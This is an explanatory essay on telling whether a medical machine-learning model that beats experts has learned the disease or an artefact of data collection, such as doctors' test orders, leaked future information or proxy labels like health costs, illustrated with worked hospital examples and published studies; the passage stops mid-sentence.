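# How to tell whether a model that outperforms experts has learned the target or an artefact of how its data were collected

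## What a model can learn besides the target

A machine-learning model makes predictions from patterns in past cases. In medicine these cases usually come from archives of scans or from electronic health records (EHRs), which hold a hospital's tests, treatments, notes and billing codes. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions for many cases come close to the right answers supplied with them. Some models match specialists, and a few do things that no specialist can. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) lists several, including software that detects atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from a tracing recorded while the heart was beating normally, and software that infers a person's sex from a photograph of the retina.

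The same review also lists failures. One skin-cancer model was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers tended to appear next to cancers in its data. On past cases, this model and the retina model look alike. Both get right answers by means that no doctor uses, so a high score does not show an overseer whether a model has learned the target or an artefact.

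### Target, label and record

The target is the thing in the world that the model is supposed to predict, such as a disease. The model trains on a label, which is a recorded value treated as the right answer, for example a diagnosis code or a radiologist's report. The label may differ from the target, and training teaches the model to predict only the label.

A patient's record depends on the data-generating process, meaning everything that decided which cases were recorded, what was measured, when and by whom, including the experts' own behaviour. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) divides the process into how staff observe something, which things they choose to observe, and when. Those choices depend on the clinician's developing picture of the patient, but also on circumstances such as whether the patient came in by ambulance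 and which team was on duty.

Clinicians' choices about when to test have a surprisingly strong effect on the data. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of white blood cell counts. On average, patients with abnormal counts have better three-year survival than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours. Clinicians order blood tests in the middle of the night when they are worried about a patient, and that worry predicted survival better than the count did. The paper uses the term "clinician-initiated data" for entries that exist because a clinician decided to act, such as the order for a non-routine test, but not the result, which describes the patient's body.

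Leakage is information about the label that reaches the model through the data-generating process and will be missing or different when people use the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, traced it to how data are collected, sampled or prepared, and found reports of it affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. Many authors use the word only for temporal leakage, where the model receives information from after the moment of prediction.

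A shortcut is a rule learned by a model that predicts the label in the collected data without tracking the target, and that fails when the data are collected differently. A confounder is a variable in the data, such as the hospital or the scanner, that is linked to both the input and the label and so creates a misleading association between them. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the two words interchangeably, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends against.

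Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language, was in fact reading the faces of the people who asked him questions, and he failed when he could not see a face. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this effect with several machine-learning problems that had separate names ("dataset bias", "covariate shift", the "tank legend") and calls them all shortcut learning. It also describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The source for the rat story is a personal communication, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. The paper adapts a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set down in 1903 for interpreting animals, and says that a model should not be credited with a high-level ability if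 a shortcut would explain the result just as well.

### A model that sees only the test order

The usual score for a model that ranks patients by risk is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *ROC Analysis for Paired Comparison Data* (2022) explains that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen well one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

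In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of the 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors order a test for the patients who worry them, and those patients are more likely than the rest to have the disease.

| | Test ordered | No test ordered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Well | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose a model's only input is whether a doctor ordered a certain test, without the result. It flags 80 of the 100 ill patients (80% sensitivity) and leaves 810 of the 900 well patients unflagged (90% specificity).

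The AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one ill and one well patient, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. In 72% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9), the ill patient has an order and the well patient has none, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 26%, both have an order or neither does, so their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. The area formula in *Optimizing ROC Curves with a Sort-Based Surrogate Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2021) gives the same total by adding two areas under the curve, 0.04 and 0.81.

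This is a respectable score for a model that has no medical information. For comparison, in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023), Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues built a real model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age, sex and the measurements that nurses take when a patient arrives at an emergency department. That model scored 0.77 on held-out patients.

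The one-input model's AUROC can fall to 0.5 even if the patients and the disease stay the same. At a hospital that tests everybody on arrival, the model gives every patient the same score, so every pair ties. The same thing happens at the original hospital if staff run the model an hour earlier, before any doctor has ordered a test.

### Why training and ordinary testing do not catch it

Most training procedures look for the model *f* that makes the average error as small as possible:

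$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is everything the model receives about patient *i*, *y* is the label, and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The formula has no term for where each part of *x* came from. In the invented hospital, a model with no inputs does best by predicting a 10% risk for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.090. If its input is whether the test was ordered, it can predict 47% for patients with an order and 2.4% for those without, which lowers the error to 0.062. A blood protein present in 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the well ones would lower the error by exactly the same amount, so training would not distinguish the protein from the order.

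Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. Let *Y* be the outcome, *A* the traces of clinicians' actions and *V* all the other inputs. If error is measured by logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, adding *A* lowers the best achievable error by exactly *I*(*Y*; *A* | *V*), the information that *A* carries about *Y* beyond what *V* already holds. The reduction is the same whether that information comes from the disease or the doctor. It follows that any model whose error is above the optimum by less than this amount must be using the action traces, because no model can get that close without them. So where the traces carry such information, training the model better does not stop it from using them.

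Models often rely on a shortcut even when the data also contain enough of the real signal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reviews explanations for this, including that models tend to learn whatever is easiest and to favour clean features over noisy ones. For example, a test order is a single yes or no, so it can be easier to learn than signs of early disease, which are faint and spread over many measurements. But the survey also cites cases where models learned a spurious feature that was no easier to learn than the intended one.

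The standard safeguard is to hold back a random part of the data and score the finished model on it. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the same doctors saw the held-back patients. In a held-back set of 200 of the 1,000 patients, about 20 will be ill, about 16 of those will have a test order, and the AUROC will again be near 0.85.

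Geirhos and colleagues trained a toy network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes were in other positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on more pictures from the same source, however many, could not show which rule it had learned.

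A model can come to rely on a shortcut in two ways, which call for different responses. Sometimes the best possible model for the collected data has to use the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of surgical ink around suspicious moles. The doctor who drew the marks may have had information that the photograph lacks, so a model that ignored the ink would do worse on those photographs. In other cases, a model that doesn't use the shortcut would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

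Their own experiments concern this second problem. In one, they trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary held-out data. Their scores varied much more on most of the tests designed to expose weaknesses such as reliance on word overlap. Held-out accuracy was usually a poor predictor of those scores, so choosing the version with the highest accuracy is not much better than choosing at random if the aim is to avoid shortcuts.

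### What would settle the matter

More data of the same kind cannot expose a shortcut, but data of another kind might. For any model that outperforms experts, we should therefore ask whether it still performs well when the data are collected differently, and whether it does so at the moment of intended use. The one-input model fails the first test in the hospital that tests everyone, and fails the second in its own hospital when it is used an hour too early. Yang and colleagues propose nearly the same two questions as a condition for using clinical AI, and argue that checks for leakage, overall scores and tests at other hospitals do not answer them.

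The criterion deliberately leaves out whether the model reasons as a doctor would. Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating at all. Radiologists want to know who ordered the film and why, and pathologists ask what led to the biopsy, so they see no reason why a model that can infer such things should not use them. I think this is right as long as the clue will still be there, with the same meaning, when someone relies on the prediction. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a spurious clue if the aim is to classify the bird by its body, but the relevant one if the aim is to classify it by habitat.

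The criterion can also be wrong in either direction. A model that has learned the target can fail at a new hospital because of different units, different codes for the same laboratory test, or a harder mix of cases. If doctors at the new hospital order tests in the same way as doctors at the old one, a model that relies on that pattern can still pass. A pass is evidence against a suspected shortcut only when the change in setting would have broken that shortcut, so it helps to know the five main ways shortcuts arise.

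1. Information from the future. Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge, so a model that predicts death from the codes of the same stay has the benefit of hindsight. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* notes that one such code is brain death.
2. Recorded expert judgment. A test order or a ring of surgical ink carries a clinician's suspicion into the data. The entry may well be on file at the moment of prediction, so a check of the timestamps will pass it.
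3. A label that measures something else. In some public datasets for autism screening, the label comes from a questionnaire score, and the answers to the questionnaire are among the inputs. A model with those inputs rebuilds the scoring rule, as *Label leakage unmasked* points out, and need not discover anything about autism.
4. Selection of who is recorded. A skin-imaging model learned to tell sepsis patients from a comparison group of healthy volunteers and people having pancreatic surgery, and reached an AUROC of 0.91. On new intensive-care patients it managed 0.73, according to *AI-powered skin spectral imaging enables instant sepsis diagnosis and outcome prediction*.
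5. Marks of site or device. Kelly and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that drew on the make of the scanner, and a pneumonia model that had learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines.

The routes overlap. The hip-fracture model also used a flag marking some scans "urgent", which records a doctor's judgment, and hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too sick to leave their beds.

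### Three verdicts

An overseer can conclude that the model has learned one of three things. It may have learned the target, in which case its signal reflects the patient's condition and remains predictive when data collection changes. It may have learned what the experts already suspected. Or it may have learned an artefact, which is useless outside the dataset. Lasko and colleagues describe a pure case of an artefact. A research team collects mostly positive cases from one source and mostly negative cases from another, then numbers the patients in that order. A model trained on these data learns to use low patient numbers as a sign of disease.

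The conclusion that a model has learned doctors' suspicions causes the most confusion, because a suspicion is real information about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe such a model as looking over the clinician's shoulder, and they insist that it still has value. In the invented hospital, patients with a test order have a 47% chance of being ill, and the others have a 2.4% chance. A manager deciding which patients get the monitored beds, or how many nurses the night shift needs, can use that ranking even though it came from the doctors, because it collects in one place what dozens of people have separately noticed.

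The same model is useless as an early warning. The patients who need a warning are the 20 who are ill but whom no doctor has thought to test, and the model gives each of them a risk of 2.4%, well below the hospital average of 10%. Prasad and colleagues describe what they call an "awareness deadlock", in which the doctor suspects nothing and orders no test, the software treats the missing test as a sign of health, and the low score reassures the doctor. They argue that such a tool can be worse than none. Their example is a published sepsis model, with a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, whose developers replaced every missing value with –9,999. Lactate rises in the blood in sepsis, so this gave an impossibly healthy result to patients whose lactate nobody had been worried enough to measure.

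A model can also overestimate risk. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack and orders a troponin test, which checks for damage to heart muscle. The result is normal, and the doctor rules out a heart attack. A model that has learned from orders may still rate the patient as high risk until the doctor's next action is recorded. That rating may lead the doctor to look for a danger that the model inferred only from the original order.

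A model that raises alerts days before an illness appears may still only be detecting that a doctor is already concerned. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which a clinician becomes concerned, always correctly, and orders a test. The order prompts the model to raise an alert a moment later, and the illness becomes apparent some days after that. The model's AUROC is 1 and its alerts can precede the illness by any number of days, yet every alert comes after the doctor has become concerned. Real models can come close to this pattern. Some trained on billing data alone nearly match models with the full record, and one widely used sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance once evaluators excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to plan treatment.

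A model that relies on doctors' suspicion is only as accurate as that suspicion. In a second constructed example, Yang and colleagues train a model on equal numbers of patients from two groups of doctors, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The model gives a risk of 75% whenever a doctor acts. It is then 90% accurate among patients of the better doctors and 60% accurate among patients of the others. Since both groups act equally often, a hospital that tracked only the number of orders would not notice the difference. These figures are calculated from assumptions rather than measured, but they show how a model could do well at a teaching hospital and badly at a clinic with less experienced staff, where people would most want its help.

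Sometimes the data are not enough to tell whether a model has learned the target or doctors' suspicions. Suppose that every ill patient has a test order and no well patient does. In one hospital, doctors ordered the tests because they spotted each case. In another, a routine protocol ordered them automatically whenever a patient's condition triggered it, and no doctor suspected anything. Yang and colleagues show that the two hospitals can produce identical records and identical models, so someone has to find out why the tests were ordered.

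## Check what the experts were compared on

A claim that a model outperforms experts rests on two scores, the model's and the experts', and an overseer can start by checking how the researchers produced them. This requires only the published study, not access to the model or its data. Four questions cover most of the ways the comparison can go wrong.

1. Did both sides have the same information? The model may receive inputs that the experts never saw, and the experts may lose something they normally rely on, such as the sight of the patient.
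2. Did both sides answer the same question, and is it one that the experts answer in their work?
3. Did both sides face the same cases, and does the mix resemble the one in practice?
4. Did either side influence the label? If the right answer comes from the experts' own decisions, a high score may only mean agreement with them.

The same questions apply to other contests, such as those between people and language models at forecasting.

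### A sepsis model against four internists

van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, trained a model on 1,244 sepsis patients from the emergency department of a Dutch hospital. The model and four internists then predicted which of another 100 patients would die within 31 days. Thirteen did. The model caught 12 of the 13 deaths (92% sensitivity) and raised 19 false alarms among the 87 survivors (78% specificity). The average doctor caught about nine deaths and raised about 23 false alarms. The AUROC was 0.85 for the model and 0.74 for the doctors.

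The doctors and the model answered the same question in the same form. The form matters because the AUROC of yes-or-no answers is the average of their sensitivity and specificity, which can put doctors at a disadvantage against a model that gives graded risks. The model's AUROC of 0.85 is also the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the researchers seem to have scored its yes-or-no answers too.

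The information was less equal. Both sides had vital signs, medical history and laboratory results from the first two hours. The model also received the time of the laboratory request and, for every blood test, a flag showing whether a result was present. The doctors worked from a simulated health record and might have noticed a missing result, but they had not learned from 1,244 past cases what a missing result tends to mean at that hospital. They also could not see the patients, which the paper acknowledges may have lowered their score.

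Other doctors had seen these patients and decided which tests to order, so the flags could have carried information about what those doctors suspected. One possible explanation of the result is that doctors who had met the patients judged them better than doctors who had not, and that the model's predictions drew on the first group's judgment. We can't tell from the study how likely this is, because both reported versions of the model included the flags. Lipase was among the model's more important inputs, which hints at this explanation. Doctors usually measure this enzyme when they suspect a problem with the pancreas, and it is not a common predictor of death from sepsis.

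The label, death from any cause, is better because it came from the hospital's records and the four internists had no influence on it. The model and the internists were given the same mix of cases, but the study left out 53 patients with fewer than four laboratory results, who may well be the ones their doctors were least worried about.

The test was also very small. van Doorn and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 95% for the model's sensitivity, which is far too narrow for 13 deaths. An exact calculation for 12 out of 13 gives 64% to nearly 100%, which includes the doctors' 72%. The p-values for the difference in AUROC run from 0.032 to 0.189, so not all of them meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The study is weak evidence that the model predicts death better than doctors reading a file, and it provides no evidence about doctors at the bedside.

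### EchoNext against cardiologists

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap, common test that records the heart's electrical activity. Diagnosing structural heart disease, which includes faulty valves and weak pumping, normally requires an echocardiogram, a more expensive ultrasound scan. EchoNext is a neural network designed to detect the disease from the ECG alone. Its developers, at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, trained it on about 800,000 ECGs paired with echocardiograms.

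They then tested it on 150 ECGs against 13 cardiologists, who produced 3,200 readings, half of them with the model's output. EchoNext was right 77.3% of the time. The cardiologists were right 64% of the time on their own and 69% with the model's help, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*. The 77% is the share of all ECGs that the model classified correctly, though the hospital describes it as the share of structural heart disease that EchoNext identified. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) gives a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 80.7%, which fit correct results for 45 of 62 people with the disease and 71 of 88 without it. With 150 ECGs, the margin of error on the model's accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 84%, which is still above the unaided cardiologists' 64%.

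The model and the cardiologists had more equal information here than in the sepsis comparison. Both read the same tracings, and a tracing doesn't record which tests a doctor ordered. The performance gap is therefore decent evidence that ECGs contain something cardiologists do not use. It may be a sign of disease, but it could also reflect something else, such as the patient's age or the recording equipment.

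EchoNext beat cardiologists at detecting heart disease from ECGs, a task they had learned not to attempt. In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), Pierre Elias, who led the project, said he was taught in medical school that an ECG cannot reveal heart failure or valve disease. A cardiologist who suspects either one orders an echocardiogram. The result is therefore weak evidence of how EchoNext compares with a cardiologist's full assessment of a patient.

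The labels come from echocardiogram reports written by clinicians, so the labels include some expert judgment. They exist only for people who had an echocardiogram, and *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* points out that access, cost and referral patterns influence who gets one. About 41% of the people in the contest had the disease, far more than in the general population.

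The developers also ran EchoNext on a more realistic mix of patients, using ECGs from nearly 85,000 people who had never had an echocardiogram. It rated about 9% of them as high risk. Roughly half of that group later had the scan, and nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease, about double the usual rate for a first scan. This is more informative than the contest, because nobody had yet sent these patients for a scan. But the other half of the high-risk group had no scan, and doctors may have chosen to scan the patients who already looked ill.

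### A language model against doctors without references

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate a case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The diagnostician starts with a summary of two or three sentences, asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases a finding only when the diagnostician asks.

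MAI-DxO got 80% of the diagnoses right, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The 21 doctors, from the US and the UK, averaged 20%, and the best of them reached 41%. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the headline figures for MAI-DxO cover all 304. MAI-DxO tended to do better on the newest cases, so this mismatch did not favour it.

The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was reasonable, since the cases and their answers are online, but doctors look things up in ordinary practice. They also refer patients to specialists, and all 21 doctors tested were generalists, 17 of them in primary care.

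A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows how much the ban on references mattered. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% and generalists who could consult references scored 36%. Doctors without references scored 22%, according to the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). If the two sets of doctors were otherwise comparable, references account for 14 points of the 61-point gap. The remaining 47 points are a large lead, but the generalists were still working alone. The lead was smaller on cases from American emergency admissions, at 80% to 47%.

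Nori and colleagues also could not measure how often the system would find disease in healthy people, because every patient in the journal's cases had something seriously wrong. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) includes an experiment that used randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency room instead of hand-picked cases. The language model and the doctors gave opinions at three fixed points (triage, the first examination by a doctor, and admission), and the model still did better.

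Microsoft's researchers also found an artefact in their own test. In early trials, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a contestant ordered a test that the published case did not mention. This showed contestants which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed. The researchers changed the gatekeeper so it invents a plausible result instead. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies found eight that were potentially problematic and none that revealed the diagnosis.

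### What the experts have that the model lacks

An expert can score worse than a model and still have information that the model lacks. For instance, a doctor may learn from a conversation that a bleeding patient takes blood thinners, a fact missing from the model's inputs. If the doctor uses this fact but weighs the other evidence badly enough, the model will still score higher.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this. Let *X* be the model's inputs, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. The test starts from the assumption that the expert adds nothing:

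$$H_0:\quad Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

The test looks for evidence against the assumption that, among cases with the same inputs, the expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome.

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors on the real data.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
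4. Repeat the previous step many times, for example 1,000. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled datasets in which the expert makes fewer errors than in the real one, with ties broken at random.

If the expert has no extra information, the swaps should raise accuracy about as often as they lower it. If the real predictions are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert must be distinguishing cases that the model cannot.

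Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three American hospitals. They compared the doctors with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and haemoglobin. They treated the decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

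| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is much more accurate than the doctors, partly because doctors would rather admit many patients unnecessarily than send home one who is in danger. The swap test used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair could change the number of errors in only 44 pairs, those where the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one had a bad outcome. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine inputs, each of these pairs would be a coin toss,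 and a result this good would occur less than once in ten billion attempts. So no model that uses only those inputs could capture everything the doctors knew.

This result has one weakness. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as a bad outcome, and only patients in hospital can receive it, so admission may itself make a bad outcome more likely to appear in the data. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is small here because a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data include patients who were sent home and came back. They also acknowledge that the test does not account for experts whose decisions affect the outcome.

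An overseer can run the same test on a complex model by pairing patients to whom it gives the same risk, but this needs a lot of data. In the sepsis study, 100 patients make 50 pairs, and at most 13 of those could contain one death and one survivor. A negative result is also hard to interpret. If the model's inputs include the tests a doctor ordered, the doctor may seem to add nothing because those orders already reflect what the doctor suspected.

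### What a win establishes

The one-input model from the invented hospital could beat experts in a comparison that looks fair. Suppose a panel of outside doctors reads the patients' files, without the test orders, and achieves 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Their AUROC is 0.75, and the model's is 0.85. The model and the panel judged the same patients, both answered yes or no, and neither influenced the label. The model wins only because it has the test orders, which reflect what the doctors on the ward suspected.

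The model's lead might disappear if the overseer noticed that the panel lacked the test orders and supplied them. In a real study with hundreds of inputs, such a mismatch is much easier to miss. Even when both sides have identical inputs, as with EchoNext, a win shows only that the model predicted the label better than those experts did on those cases. The overseer still has to find out why the model did better, and a wide margin doesn't help, because leakage can produce one too.

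## Check what the label records

A model can beat experts because researchers scored both against a label that doesn't always match the target. The model learns to predict the label, whereas experts usually try to judge the target. Where the label is wrong, this scoring penalises experts who judge the target correctly and rewards the model for repeating the error. Researchers can't detect this from the model's score, because they calculate it from the same label.

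### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims, and sicker patients tend to have higher costs.

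The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

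The gap arose because Black patients received less care for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were, and this one did, even though race was not among its inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows the share of each total that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

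| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, and none does badly on the others. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

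The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. The inputs and the training process stayed the same, so most of the bias came from the label.

The true gap may be larger than these figures show. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses in the health record, and patients need to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so their records may be missing more of their illnesses.

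### Treatment that prevents the recorded outcome

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another program, which produced rules that people could read, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than those without it.

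Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but the label recorded what happened after treatment. To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know what would happen without that treatment.

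Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home and 6% die when treated in intensive care, while the average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. (The average is close to the real one, but the other two figures are invented.) A model that gives asthmatic patients a 6% risk matches the death rate in the labels exactly, but a hospital that uses it to decide whom to admit will send home people with a 20% risk. A doctor who rates the same patients as high-risk is right about the danger but scores worse than the model on past cases.

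The project's leaders decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, which had learned the same rule about asthma, because they could see the mistake and correct it. They were more worried about similar rules that they had no way of noticing. Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural network. Caruana and colleagues reasonably infer that it was there, since the other models had learned it from the same kind of data.

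Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from that project, using a method that graphs the effect of each input. The model's AUROC of 0.857 was the best of the five methods they compared. It too learned that asthma lowers risk, and it learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

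An expert can delete or redraw the asthma graph, but that doesn't reveal the true risk. If nearly all asthmatic patients went to intensive care, the records contain very little information about what happens to asthmatic patients without it.

A model already in use can distort later labels in the same way. When its warnings help patients avoid a bad outcome, the health record shows people with dangerous signs who did well. Future models trained on those records perform worse, according to research by Vaid and colleagues described in Newswise (2023).

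### Outcomes known only for the patients doctors chose to test

Labels often exist only for people whom experts decided to test or treat. This is called the selective labels problem, and it can make a model that copies doctors look better than one that detects the disease.

In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, doctors order a test for 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Suppose the test is always right and the label comes from its result. The 20 ill patients without a test never get a diagnosis. If researchers label everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, they mislabel those 20.

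One model uses only whether a doctor ordered the test. Another detects the disease itself, flagging 90% of ill patients and 5% of well patients, whether or not they were tested.

| AUROC measured against | Model that sees only the test order | Model that detects the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True state of all patients | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Recorded diagnoses, with untested patients counted as well | 0.95 | 0.92 |
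| Test results, with untested patients left out | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The worse model scores higher on recorded diagnoses. It finds every recorded case, because only tested patients can become recorded cases. The better model loses marks for correctly flagging 18 untested patients as ill. Excluding untested patients corrects the ranking in this example, but it also removes every patient whom doctors overlooked, and in a real hospital a model may perform differently on those patients.

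Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency department visits to find out whether doctors tested the right patients for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheter examination after only 2.9% of visits. The label was whether a tested patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, which 14.6% did. The 97% of visits without a test had no label.

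The model rated many untested patients as high-risk. If its predictions were right, testing these patients would have revealed 2,738 blockages, in a held-out sample where doctors had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not believe that doctors had missed so many. Doctors can see things that the model's inputs left out, such as how the patient looks and the result of an ECG. When the researchers added ECG tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every untested patient in the highest-risk group.

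They therefore looked for an outcome that did not require a test. They checked whether each untested patient was diagnosed late with a blockage, developed a dangerous heart rhythm or died within the next 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had one of these events and 3.3% died. Clinical guidelines suggest that doctors consider testing when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The death figure is the most reliable because it comes from Social Security data, which include deaths whether or not the patient was tested. The other events appear only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the total is probably too low.

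The doctors might still have recognised the danger and left these patients untested because they were too frail for treatment. To check, the researchers excluded everyone who had received an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the remaining high-risk patients, 4.3% had an event within 30 days, still twice the threshold.

They also compared shifts on which staff tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third. Patients on average did not benefit significantly. The comparison depends on the shifts being alike in other ways, and it cannot show what testing would do for patients whom staff on any shift would leave untested.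 Still, it supports the conclusion that the model had found some patients whom doctors overlooked, although far fewer than its raw predictions implied.

### Other diseases in the comparison group

A label can also group conditions that an overseer would want to keep apart, as happens with models that predict pancreatic cancer from past diagnosis codes. *Cancer Informatics* describes one such project, in which Placido and colleagues used data from 6 million patients in Denmark (24,000 with the cancer) and 3 million American veterans (3,900 with the cancer).

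*Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records* (Reincke and Aghaeepour, 2025) tested a leading model of this type on 2.3 million new patients. The model predicted pancreatic cancer, so it passed the usual test of performance on outside data, but its scores also correlated with ovarian cancer.

The label divided patients into those with pancreatic cancer and everyone else, so patients with ovarian cancer were grouped with healthy people. Confusing two rare diseases barely lowers a model's AUROC under such a label. Suppose that 400 of 100,000 people develop pancreatic cancer, the same proportion as in the Danish data, and another 200 develop ovarian cancer. A model that gives all 600 the same high score and everyone else a lower one cannot tell the two cancers apart. Its AUROC for pancreatic cancer is still 0.999, because only 200 of the 99,600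 people without pancreatic cancer have the same score as those who develop it.

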